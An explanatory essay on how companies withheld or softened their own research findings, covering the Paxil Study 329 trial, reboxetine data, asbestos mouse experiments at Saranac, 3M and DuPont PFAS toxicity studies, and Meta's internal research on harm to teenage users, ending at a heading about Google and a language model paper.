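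The article came out in July 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. It had 22 authors, led by Martin Keller of Brown University, and concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective". According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a paper on industry ghostwriting, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft, and the article thanked her for "editorial assistance". The article's authors have denied that it was ghostwritten. SmithKline Beecham sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use the FDA never approved.

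New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for consumer fraud in 2004, and the company settled that year, agreeing to put its trial results online. In 2012 it paid $3 billion to settle federal civil and criminal charges over several drugs. The charges included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents. The government also alleged that the company had helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article.

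Outside researchers re-analysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015). They found that neither paroxetine nor imipramine worked for these patients and that both did more harm than the placebo. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data*, they reached the second conclusion after obtaining the original forms on which doctors had recorded what happened to 34 percent of the patients. They judged that some events the company had recorded as unstable mood were suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Some of the re-analysts had criticised the 2001 article for years, and classifying such events takes judgement. But the company had already reached the same conclusion about whether the drug worked, and had told the FDA so.

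Study 329 meets all four tests for suppression. The people who decided what to publish knew the result, wrote down a plan, and gave a commercial reason, and doctors read the opposite of what the company knew. The FDA knew the result too, but that did little to help those doctors.

The article is still in print. In September 2025, a lawyer who had represented families of young people who died by suicide after taking Paxil sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier. Three weeks later the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice warning readers that an article may be unreliable. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) quotes an editor at another journal who complained that the notice didn't specify the concerns. Retraction Watch reported that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer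 had no standing to bring it, while the journal's review was still open. The lawyer has since filed another suit, which asks only that Elsevier attach a corrective notice before customers pay for the article, according to Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*.

### Reboxetine

Doctors never saw some of the trials of reboxetine, another antidepressant. Several European countries approved it in 1997. The FDA rejected it in 2001 for "a lack of compelling evidence of efficacy", after seeing later American and Canadian trials. The European approvals stood because no procedure required regulators there to review them when another agency decided differently.

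A German institute that assesses treatments for the public health insurers later reviewed the drug. *Finding studies on reboxetine* (Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser, 2010), written by members of its staff, describes how the institute asked the manufacturer, Pfizer, for a list of all its trials, published and unpublished, but Pfizer did not provide a complete one. The staff used references in other articles to work out that at least 16 trials had tested the drug on about 4,600 patients, but they could get adequate data on only about 1,600. In June 2009 the institute announced that it could not assess reboxetine and that the drug's benefit was therefore unproven. Pfizer replied publicly that it had supplied enough data, but then handed over most of the rest.

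In *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (2010), Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients and found that data on 74 percent of the patients were unpublished, rising to 86 percent for the comparison with a placebo. In the only published placebo trial that counted how many patients recovered almost completely, 48 percent of those taking reboxetine did so, against 27 percent on the placebo. With the six unpublished trials added, the figures were 43 and 39 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients on reboxetine were also about twice as likely to drop out because of side effects, 12 percent against 6 percent. Reboxetine did worse than the most commonly prescribed type of antidepressant, whereas the published trials had shown no significant difference.

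Eyding and colleagues called reboxetine "ineffective", which may be too strong. A Pfizer spokesman called it "an effective treatment option", Fierce Pharma reported. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs*, a much larger analysis that also sought out unpublished trials, found that all 21 beat a placebo, though reboxetine was among the weakest. *Allowing for non-adherence to treatment in a randomized controlled trial* reports very little difference between reboxetine and a standard antidepressant after six weeks. It also notes that analysts often treat everyone who drops out as a failure, which puts a drug with unpleasant side effects at a disadvantage. Doctors choosing an antidepressant still had good reason to want the missing trials.

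Pfizer clearly withheld trials, at least until the publicity became uncomfortable. It is harder to establish that the company did so to hide unfavourable results, because no document comparable to the 1998 paper on paroxetine has shown its motive. Pfizer had also inherited almost all of these trials from companies it took over. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, Essex Pharma at first failed to supply study reports on its drug mirtazapine for the same review. When the reports arrived, they didn't change the institute's conclusion. So a company may refuse to hand over trials that would do it no harm, perhaps out of habit or a general dislike of disclosure.

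### What registration lets outsiders see

The FDA's list helped only researchers willing to search its files, and for years some of those files were available only on request. A public registry gives everyone some of the same information. The American government opened one, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its researchers had registered it before it began. In 2005 registrations rose 73 percent in five months.

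Outsiders can learn from a registry entry that a trial exists, which the disclosure theorem assumes they know, and what the trial is meant to measure. They can then ask why no article followed, or notice if an article leads with a different measure.

Registering a trial doesn't reveal its result, so a 2007 American law required companies and other sponsors to post results, generally within a year of finishing a trial, or face fines of up to $10,000 a day. Wieseler and colleagues noted that the law exempted trials completed before September 27, 2007 and drugs that the FDA had never approved. Both exemptions applied to reboxetine. A later rule, in force since 2017, extended the requirement to unapproved drugs, but those older trials remain exempt.

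Even a sponsor that complies may not reveal much. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports that staff at the German institute checked how fully different documents described a trial's methods and results. The long reports that companies write for regulators were complete on 90 percent of the items checked, registry entries on 51 percent and journal articles on 46 percent.

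Many sponsors don't report trial results as the law requires. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers about 4,200 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 41 percent of them on time and 64 percent overall. By 2022, according to Turner and colleagues, the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

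The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from heart research. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 published later, after registration began. About half of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure, which researchers in earlier decades could have presented as the main finding.

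Registration may not explain all of this large drop. Ordinary treatment of heart disease had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and other research standards changed over the same years. The study also provides little direct evidence about companies, since the government paid for the trials. But if registration was the cause, publicly funded researchers had also been choosing their outcomes after seeing the data.

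### Journals and universities

Companies can reply that journals prefer positive results, so a missing trial may be one that editors rejected. In their 2008 antidepressant study, Turner and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had turned them down. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who worked on that study, had named the tendency for negative results to go unpublished the "file drawer problem" in 1979. In his worst case, a treatment does nothing, 5 percent of trials find a benefit by luck, and only those trials are published.

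Rejection by journals can't be the whole explanation. Journals published the five negative trials of the two newest antidepressants, and publication rates for the older drugs varied enormously from drug to drug. Editors also didn't choose which result an article on a recast trial should lead with, though they could have asked for the original plan and refused the switch.

Universities leave trials unpublished too, and the comparison between sponsors depends on what one counts. Jones, Handler and colleagues (2013), in *Non-publication of large randomized clinical trials*, followed 585 registered trials with at least 500 participants each. Of the industry-funded trials, 32 percent remained unpublished in journals, compared with 18 percent of the others. But DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of posting results on the registry by the deadline were about three times as high for companies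 as for universities and other non-government sponsors. Large companies have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines, while a university researcher may have moved on to another grant.

These comparisons count missing trials but do not show whether their results were unfavourable. Turner and colleagues could show this for antidepressants because the FDA had judged every trial. Most university trials are never submitted to a regulator for drug approval, so there is usually no independent judgement to compare with the published conclusion.

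## What did asbestos and PFAS makers do with their own toxicity studies?

For most of the twentieth century, makers of asbestos products and industrial chemicals could test their products on animals without telling anyone. Outsiders often learned of those tests only decades later, from documents that victims' lawyers had obtained. Drug companies, by contrast, have to tell the FDA about a trial before they begin it.

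### The asbestos letters

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that doesn't burn, and manufacturers used it in insulation, textiles and brake linings. Inhaled fibres can cause cancer and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs.

On October 1, 1935, Sumner Simpson, president of the brake-lining maker Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, the chief lawyer of the asbestos company Johns-Manville, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." He called the publishers of the trade magazine *Asbestos* "very decent" for not reprinting English articles on dust control and asbestosis. A law firm that represents victims reproduces the letter in *Five Decades of Deceit*. According to the podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, Brown acknowledged that their attitude was "ostrich-like".

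The letter is good evidence of motive, but it concerns other people's articles, which had already appeared in Britain and which Simpson hoped American readers wouldn't come across. The evidence about research that the companies paid for and controlled comes from a laboratory in upstate New York.

### Tumours in the Saranac mice

Johns-Manville began paying for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in 1929, according to Science for the People's podcast *Asbestos*. In November 1936, nine asbestos companies signed a joint contract worth about $5,000 a year. The contract made the results the "property of those advancing the required funds", who would publish them only "if deemed desirable", the podcast reports. A podcast is a weak source for the terms of a contract, but better sources support this account. One sponsor later described the laboratory's report in almost the same words. Gerrit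 Schepers, who ran the laboratory in the 1950s, wrote in *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (1995) that an earlier director, LeRoy Gardner, did not have the sponsors' permission to publish.

Gardner exposed mice to the dust of chrysotile, one of the main types of asbestos. His handwritten notes, which Schepers printed, describe 11 of the mice. Nine had tumours, a rate about six times as high as usual for the laboratory's mice of that kind. The mice had not developed asbestosis, so the fibres seemed able to cause tumours without scarring the lungs first.

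Gardner reported the figure to Johns-Manville in 1943. He apparently also advised Brown to leave cancer out of the report, though the podcast is the only source here for that. Schepers says the companies became frightened and refused to support further work on cancer. Gardner then asked the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, to pay for a better experiment, with mice less prone to cancer and a proper control group. He died in 1946 before doing it.

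In September 1948 the laboratory produced a report on its asbestos experiments, and Brown sent it to the other sponsors with his comments. An executive of Keasbey & Mattison (1948), one of the nine companies, replied that the report was confidential and belonged to those who had paid for the work. He called the tumour experiments "inconclusive" and wanted the whole paragraph headed "Neoplasm" (tumour) deleted. He accepted Brown's invitation to discuss the report at Johns-Manville.

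Gardner's successor, Arthur Vorwald, published a version in 1951. According to Schepers, it repeated Gardner's descriptions of the animals' lungs almost word for word but did not mention the mouse tumours. Kenneth Lynch, a pathologist who had published one of the first American reports linking asbestosis and lung cancer, had read Gardner's manuscript and recommended publishing it unchanged.

The laboratory also held evidence about people. When Schepers visited in 1949 for the South African government, he found a file on 11 Quebec asbestos workers with cancer, two of whom had mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane around the lungs. The Quebec mine owners' lawyer had brought the case materials there confidentially. The companies' medical directors in Quebec knew of only six lung cancers, because they looked after current employees and the lawyer was collecting cases among retired ones. Schepers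 told them about the file and the mice. Vorwald rebuked him for it, and the slides of the mouse tumours disappeared from the files. Brown asked him to withdraw his thesis describing the cases, then flew to South Africa to retrieve a copy, which made officials there more interested. This is Schepers's own account, written more than forty years later, and it portrays him favourably.

### How strong was the evidence?

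The epidemiologist Philip Enterline suggested in 1993 that Gardner had seen nothing worse than adenomas, benign tumours that mice often develop on their own. Schepers replied by publishing the notes and maintained that most of the tumours were malignant.

Gardner's notes on the nine mice are mixed. He described one tumour as a large cancer that had spread to the liver and spleen, and another mouse had masses scattered through its abdomen. But he described four of the mice as having adenomas or similar growths, put question marks against his diagnosis of two others, and called one tumour "debatable". He did not run a control group alongside the experiment. Science for the People reports that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health later judged the Saranac animal work too poor to use in setting an asbestos limit.

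"Inconclusive" was a defensible description of the result in 1948. A company that sincerely held that view could have published the result with a warning or paid for a better experiment. The Quebec mine owners eventually paid for the experiment Gardner had designed, which ran from 1951 to 1954. After 14 months, about 17 of the 179 mice breathing chrysotile had tumours (9.5 percent), compared with about 10 of the 181 controls (5.5 percent), a gap that could easily be due to chance. By the end of the mice's lives, the exposed group's tumour rate was 5.7 times that of the controls.

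Nobody published the second experiment either. Schepers gave the statistics to the sponsors and urged Vorwald to publish. Vorwald had taken the slides when he left and was no longer bound by the contract, but he never published. He had worked for almost three decades as an expert for asbestos companies defending lawsuits, so the sponsors may not have needed to forbid publication.

Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, concluded that the asbestos industry and many of its insurers "systematically developed and then suppressed" information that asbestos causes cancer. The Saranac record fits the charge of suppression well, but the claim that the industry systematically developed the information is harder to accept, because Gardner had not set out to look for cancer and other sponsors avoided the question. Owens-Illinois, which paid Saranac to test its Kaylo insulation, wanted to know only whether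 the dust was harmful and how soon the lungs would react. The laboratory therefore killed some animals every three months, and few were left at the age when cancer might have appeared.

It is also uncertain how much difference publication would have made. *Asbestosis and Cancer of the Lung* (1949) described a published experiment in which a fifth of the surviving mice developed lung cancer after breathing asbestos. Britain's chief inspector of factories had reported in 1947 that 13.2 percent of people with asbestosis had cancer of the lung or its lining, against 1.32 percent of those with silicosis, a similar disease caused by silica dust. American doctors who followed the literature could already have been worried. Still, Gardner was the leading American authority on dust diseases, and the industry had relied on his word for years.

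### What 3M and DuPont found

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly break down in nature, which is why people call them "forever chemicals". Two American companies, 3M and DuPont, made most of the older ones. 3M's Scotchgard fabric coating contained chemicals that turn into a PFAS called PFOS. DuPont used another, PFOA, which both companies usually called C8, to make Teflon.

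*The Devil they Knew* is based on 39 internal documents that the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained by suing DuPont. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024) and its accompanying summary describe what happened inside 3M. The table combines the two accounts.

| Date | Inside the companies | What outsiders or employees heard |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | A DuPont toxicologist finds that chemicals used with Teflon enlarge rats' livers at low doses | DuPont does not publish the study |
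| 1970 | A DuPont employee notes that C8 is "highly toxic when inhaled" | DuPont does not publish this |
| 1970s | 3M confirms that PFOS is in the general public's blood; a fairly low daily dose kills a monkey within weeks | 3M's lawyers urge its laboratory not to admit that the chemical in the blood is 3M's |
| 1980 | 3M finds fluorochemicals in its workers' blood | 3M's medical director publishes the finding and reports no ill effects |
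| 1981 | Two of eight babies born to exposed DuPont workers have eye defects | DuPont tells employees it knows of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont" |
| 1990–91 | DuPont's laboratory links C8 to testicular tumours in rats | A draft press release says C8 has no known ill effects in people at the levels found |
| 1997–2000 | A 3M chemist finds PFOS in samples from dozens of blood banks | 3M says it "isn't a health issue now, and it won't be a health issue" |

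*The Devil they Knew* gives two figures for how far the companies were ahead of public knowledge, 40 years in its summary and at least 21 in its results. The shorter figure is safer, and still a long lead, because the 40-year figure compares two different findings. In 1970 DuPont knew that a large enough dose of C8 was poisonous. Around 2011 an independent panel established that ordinary exposure was linked to kidney cancer, testicular cancer and other diseases, which DuPont could not have known in 1970. University and other researchers had also begun publishing evidence of liver damage in animals during the 1980s.

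Eight births are too few to establish what caused the birth defects, but DuPont and 3M researchers confirmed the same year that C8 had caused eye changes in rat fetuses. DuPont moved women out of the areas where they might be exposed and called this a precaution, but did not tell them about the birth defects. Managers would have had little reason to move anyone if they had thought the finding was meaningless.

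DuPont softened the results of its own liver tests before anyone outside the company saw them. In 1978 its occupational physician reported that workers near Teflon production had raised liver enzymes, a sign of possible damage, nearly four times as often as workers elsewhere in the company. DuPont had two laboratories repeat the tests. Their results followed the same pattern, but the laboratories defined "normal" enzyme levels differently. DuPont adopted the more lenient definition and reported internally that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a health problem caused by the work.

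### Kris Hansen's blood samples

In 1997, Kris Hansen had been a chemist at 3M for about a year when her boss, Jim Johnson, asked her to test human blood for the company's chemicals. She found PFOS in every American blood-bank sample. The only samples without it were collected before 3M sold products containing these chemicals or came from rural China, where few people used them. ProPublica reports that her managers kept suggesting her laboratory was contaminated, although this pattern made that unlikely. They bought new machines, each costing more than a car, and had her repeat the tests at the machine manufacturer's offices.

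Hansen then learned that 3M had made the same discovery two decades earlier. Two university researchers had found a fluorochemical in human blood in the 1970s and asked 3M whether Scotchgard might be the source. Richard Newmark, a 3M scientist, confirmed that the chemical was PFOS. According to Hansen's notes from their 1998 meeting, company lawyers urged his laboratory not to admit this.

Johnson told ProPublica that he had also known about the chemical, having identified it in blood-bank blood in the 1970s and worked out that it binds to proteins and builds up in the body. He did not tell Hansen this when he gave her the assignment, but he said he expected her to document the problem thoroughly and that "it was time."

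In 1999 Hansen presented her results to 3M's top executives. They asked who had told her to do the research and whom she had informed. She says the chief executive appeared to fall asleep. Soon afterwards her boss told her that another scientist would lead the PFOS work and that she would mostly analyse samples for other people, without asking questions about the results.

Much of this is one employee's recollection, and what Newmark told her was already twenty years old. But she took notes at the time, which the Minnesota attorney general later released. Johnson's own admission is even better evidence because it reflects badly on him.

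3M said in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, and did so by 2002, though it replaced the chemical with a related one that also builds up in people. In 2022 it promised to stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025. A spokesperson told ProPublica that its approach had evolved along with "the science and technology of PFAS", social and regulatory expectations, and the company's expectations of itself. That could explain why 3M changed its products, but not why it kept its toxicity tests secret, since those tests were part of the science.

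### The duty to report

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies that make, process or distribute a chemical to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they learn that it poses a substantial risk to health or the environment, whether or not they publish anything.

Bilott's first lawsuit, filed in 1998, uncovered DuPont's documents, and in 2004 the EPA filed two complaints against the company, which settled in December 2005. EPA (2005) announced a penalty of $10.25 million, then its largest civil administrative penalty under any environmental law, and $6.25 million of environmental projects. Seven of the eight counts were for breaching the duty to report information about human health, contamination and animal tests, which DuPont had obtained between 1981 and 2004.

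DuPont did not admit liability, the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* notes, and a spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting rules differently from the agency. Its general counsel, Stacey Mobley, told reporters that it could have fought the case "for several years" but wanted to move on, CBS News reported. The law leaves room for judgement about what counts as a substantial risk, so DuPont's explanation is plausible for some of the findings, but it is a weak excuse for not reporting birth defects that had already led the company to move its workers.

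DuPont reported about $1 billion a year in revenue connected with the chemical, so the $16.5 million fine equaled roughly six days of those sales.

Private lawsuits cost far more. One settlement with people living near DuPont's West Virginia plant paid for the independent panel that linked C8 to cancer. By February 2017 DuPont and its spin-off Chemours had agreed to pay $670.7 million to settle the claims of more than 3,500 people. In 2023 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over 13 years, while DuPont and two companies that had split from it agreed to pay $1.185 billion. A federal court approved both deals in 2024, and no company admitted liability. The deals pay for testing and cleaning drinking water, so they do not settle the claims of people who say the chemicals made them ill.

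### The four tests

Decision-makers knew about the results in all three cases. Gardner wrote to Johns-Manville, and DuPont changed its staffing because of what it learned. In 1979, according to an excerpt in Longreads (2024), 3M executives flew to San Francisco to consult a toxicologist, Harold Hodge. They told him that PFOS had killed laboratory animals and that factory workers had abnormal livers, but withheld other information.

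The second test gives a clear result only for asbestos, where a sponsor asked in writing for the tumour paragraph to be removed and the published report lacked it. For 3M, the evidence is Hansen's notes about the lawyers. The DuPont collection includes a 1994 document recording that someone "wanted this memo destroyed", which shows awareness that the contents were damaging but not a decision to withhold a particular study.

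The evidence is weakest on motive, as it usually is. Keasbey & Mattison gave a scientific reason for the deletion, and the openly commercial letter, from Simpson, predates the mouse experiments. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites internal PFAS documents describing a "science-based defense strategy" to "command the science". None of this is as blunt as SmithKline Beecham's phrase "commercially unacceptable". But the companies' lawyers were repeatedly involved in decisions about laboratory results, and lawyers usually worry about what the company may have to pay.

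The PFAS evidence is very strong on the fourth test. University researchers asked 3M directly about the chemical in people's blood, DuPont's employees read a denial, and the EPA says it went without information for up to two decades. The asbestos companies kept their own results from workers but couldn't hide the general danger, because it was in the medical journals.

These cases are nevertheless stronger than those of Hickman's answering machine or Kodak's 1989 camera. Cost or weak demand is often a good reason to shelve an invention, but sending a finished study to a journal or a regulator takes little money or effort, whatever trouble the study might cause. The main innocent explanation left is that managers doubted the result, and outsiders can check that against what the managers did next. 3M bought expensive machines to test a theory put forward by people who doubted Hansen's findings,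 and when the tests confirmed her findings, it took her off the research.

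## What did Meta do with its research on harm to users?

The asbestos and PFAS documents mostly came out decades after the research they describe. Lawsuits against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have exposed surveys, slides and staff chats that were only a few years old. Thousands of families, school districts and governments are suing social media companies, claiming that the companies knowingly got young people hooked and damaged their mental health.

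Lawyers for six school districts set out much of this evidence in a November 2025 court brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*. They quote Meta's files and sworn interviews at length, but they chose the quotations to win a case, and Meta calls them "cherry-picked".

### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, designed an experiment with the survey firm Nielsen under the code name Project Mercury. The researchers planned to ask a randomly chosen group to stay off Facebook and Instagram for a month, and compare them with people who used the apps as usual. They would use surveys, the apps' own logs and data from people's phones to measure the effects on well-being, political polarization, news reading and social life. Random selection matters because unhappy people may spend more time on social media, so comparing heavy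 users with light ones can't show whether social media causes unhappiness or unhappiness causes people to use it more.

The team ran pilot tests first. According to slides from September 2020, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. The brief's account of the project does not include the number of participants or the size of the effects.

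The districts' lawyers allege that Meta then halted the project, saying that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased the participants. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked whether that could really explain the whole effect. An employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another asked whether Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it kept bad results to itself and they leaked. The lawyers say Meta never published the results.

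In December 2020 the company answered questions from the US Senate. Asked whether it could determine if greater use of its platform among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, it answered "No", and it gave the same answer about anxiety. The lawyers call this a lie, but Project Mercury is not the best evidence for that, because nothing they quote suggests that the pilot studied teenage girls in particular. A 2019 internal report, which said young people "openly attribute" their increased anxiety and depression to Instagram, is closer to the question, although teenagers' opinions about a cause are not a measured correlation. The answer might be literally true on a narrow reading of the question, but it gave senators no indication that the company had done this research.

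### Did people feel better because they expected to?

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he said the pilot tested whether the design could overcome expectation effects, and that it could not. In his view, the pilot showed only that people who already "believed using Facebook was bad for them" felt better when they quit.

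This objection is reasonable. Drug researchers control for expectations by giving some patients a placebo, but people who give up Facebook know they have done so. Stone also said, correctly, that public studies of the same kind had found the same thing. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid randomly chosen users to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The users' self-reported well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, less than half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect.

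These participants also knew they had quit, so the experiment supports Mercury's finding without answering Stone's objection. Those who had deactivated kept using Facebook less after the payments ended, which counts against the idea that people simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But someone who felt better only because she expected to might also have cut down. A better test would be to ask people beforehand what they think of Facebook. If expectations explain the whole improvement, those who think it harmless should feel no better without it.

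Meta took part in some research on harm to users. Before the 2020 election, Allcott and other academics worked with Meta's own researchers on an experiment in which about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users deactivated their accounts, some for six weeks and others for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The team's release of these results in 2025 is evidence against a general policy of suppressing such experiments, though it took more than four years and the effects were small.

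Project Mercury meets the first of the four tests for suppression, because at least Clegg knew of the result. The reason on record for stopping the project is scientific, and the lawyers quote nobody who wanted it stopped to protect the business. Companies often leave pilots unpublished. But if Meta distrusted its pilot, it could have published it with a warning, as the asbestos companies could have done with their findings of tumours in mice, or tried a better design. There is good evidence that Meta withheld a finding, but the evidence that it did so for commercial reasons is mostly circumstantial.

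### What "prevalence" leaves out

Meta regularly publishes a figure called prevalence, its estimate of the share of all content views that go to content that breaks its rules. In one public report, the upper limit for suicide and self-harm content was 0.05 percent, or one view in 2,000. In 2021 an internal survey of nearly 250,000 users found that 6.7 percent had come across suicide or self-harm on Instagram within a week. Among users aged 13 to 15, 8.4 percent had seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to, on Instagram.

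Both figures can be right, although the lawyers present them as a contradiction. People who look at 20 posts a day see 140 a week. If one view in 2,000 is of a post that breaks the rules, and such views are spread evenly, about 7 percent of these people will see at least one such post in a week. Among people who look at 200 posts a day, about half will. If an algorithm instead sends most of the harmful posts to a few vulnerable teenagers, those teenagers will see many of them, and prevalence will still be 0.05 percent.

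Prevalence also counts only content that breaks Meta's rules. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who worked on child safety, testified in August 2026 in Oakland, California, at the trial of a case several states had brought against the company. He described videos that stop just as a falling body is cut or a bone breaks. The Los Angeles Times' *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* reports that viewers find these videos violent and distressing, but prevalence doesn't include them. Béjar said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, talked about prevalence whenever anyone asked him about harm. He told the jury that the harm found was "100 to 400 times" what prevalence captured.

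The figures for suicide and self-harm fit his range, since 6.7 is 134 times 0.05. But much of that ratio comes from counting people instead of views, so it does not mean that Meta missed 99 of every 100 harmful posts. The survey also has weaknesses, because people misremember and a friend's plea for help might count as a threat of self-harm.

Prevalence is a sensible way to judge how well moderators enforce the rules. The survey is a much better guide to how likely a child is to see something harmful, which is what a parent wants to know. A company that publishes only prevalence can make a platform look safe without stating anything false, and if it never runs the survey, it has no results to hide. Meta ran the survey and, according to the lawyers, kept the results to itself.

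Meta's published estimate of "problematic use" left out the mild cases its researchers had found. In 2018 they surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about such use, defined roughly as a feeling of having lost control that also harms sleep, work, parenting or relationships. They classed 3.1 percent of users as severe cases and 55 percent as mild ones, and Zuckerberg received the results. The company then published research giving 3.1 percent "as an upper bound". Leaving out mild cases is defensible, but calling 3.1 percent an upper bound is much harder to defend. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with reworded questions, put the figure at 12.5 percent. The lawyers say Meta has never published that figure.

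### What lawyers kept off the slides

In 2021 a whistleblower leaked some of the 2019 research, including a survey in which one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Meta then released the slides with its own annotations. One of the researchers later testified that the notes made it "sound like I was just guessing".

By 2023, some Meta employees were planning for the next leak. The company was starting a year-long study of 4,000 American teenagers. The study's title could be shortened to MYST, and one employee objected to having "a cute acronym" because it would make the research sound more interesting if it leaked.

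That July, Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, complained in an internal chat after company lawyers removed figures from a presentation for top executives. The figures covered teenagers' exposure to content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. According to the Los Angeles Times, they were removed out of concern that the executives might later have to testify about them. Fogu wrote that the team was "purposefully omitting stats that could help them properly assess the situation". He noted that children were more than twice as likely as adults to be shown dangerous content and to be bullied, and thought the figures "could change the outcome of the discussion".

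Fogu's chat shows a gap in the first test, whether the decision-makers knew the result. If lawyers keep a figure off the slides, executives can truthfully testify that they never saw it, so the test should also cover whoever removed the figure. The chat is strong evidence that lawyers kept figures off the slides, since Fogu wrote it at the time and was not trying to win a lawsuit. It is weaker evidence of the lawyers' reasons. Fogu seemed unsure how far the restriction went, because he asked whether the legal department wanted the figures shared at all.

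George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, told the Oakland jury about a project to reduce the time teenagers spent on the app. He said his team was not allowed to turn on the safety settings by default, for fear that teenagers would use the app less. This is more like shelving an invention than withholding a finding, because the team had a remedy but could not make full use of it. Defaults matter because few people change them. Only 0.38 percent of young Instagram users enrolled in its optional parental supervision between November 2023 and March 2025, according to the districts' lawyers. Meta later adopted some defaults, including automatic protections for teenagers from 2024.

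Meta denies the states' claims and says its protections for teenagers work. The states were still calling witnesses when the case settled, so the jury never heard the company's full defence.

### A verdict, a court order and a settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. The verdict does not by itself mean that Meta suppressed research. Meta has since settled with two more teenagers, one after jury selection had begun.

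The states' case focused more directly on what Meta had told the public. Before the trial, Meta asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to throw out the states' deception claims. It argued, among other things, that "social media addiction" is not an accepted diagnosis, so executives who denied that the apps were addictive could not have been lying. She refused in June 2026 in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She wrote that the executives had denied addictiveness in general terms and that a jury could reasonably find those denials untrue. She also quoted Zuckerberg's sworn answer of "Yes" when a lawyer asked whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. She ruled only that the facts were in dispute and a jury should hear them, not that Meta had deceived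 anyone.

The trial opened on August 18, and on August 26, before the jury reached a verdict, Meta settled with the attorneys general of nearly every state and territory without admitting wrongdoing. KMUW's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours. Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed. The rest depends on competitors such as YouTube and TikTok accepting similar restrictions and payments. Meta's own figure of $18 billion appears to include a separate agreement with Texas. For comparison, the company's net profit in the previous quarter was around $16 billion.

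By default, Facebook and Instagram now limit teenagers to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. The daily limit falls to one hour if the competitors join. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, offer them a non-personalized feed, and mute most notifications during school hours. The conditional terms reflect a commercial problem, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead.

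Some critics think the deal relies too much on parents. Meta's 2023 study gives them some support, because it found no association between parental supervision and how well teenagers felt they controlled their use. But a limit that applies unless a parent removes it is different from supervision that a parent has to set up.

Under the settlement, an injunction forbids Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. An independent auditor will check compliance, for five years according to Fortune (2026). Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, explain that Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices will choose the auditor together. The auditor may see raw data, internal documents and staff communications, and may take concerns straight to the committee. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness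 the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

An auditor with that access could notice if lawyers had removed a figure from a presentation, but the public might not hear about it. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta promises to regularly evaluate how often teenagers are exposed to potentially harmful experiences. The 2021 survey measured something very similar, and the public learned its results through a lawsuit.

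## What happened when Google objected to its own researchers' paper on language models?

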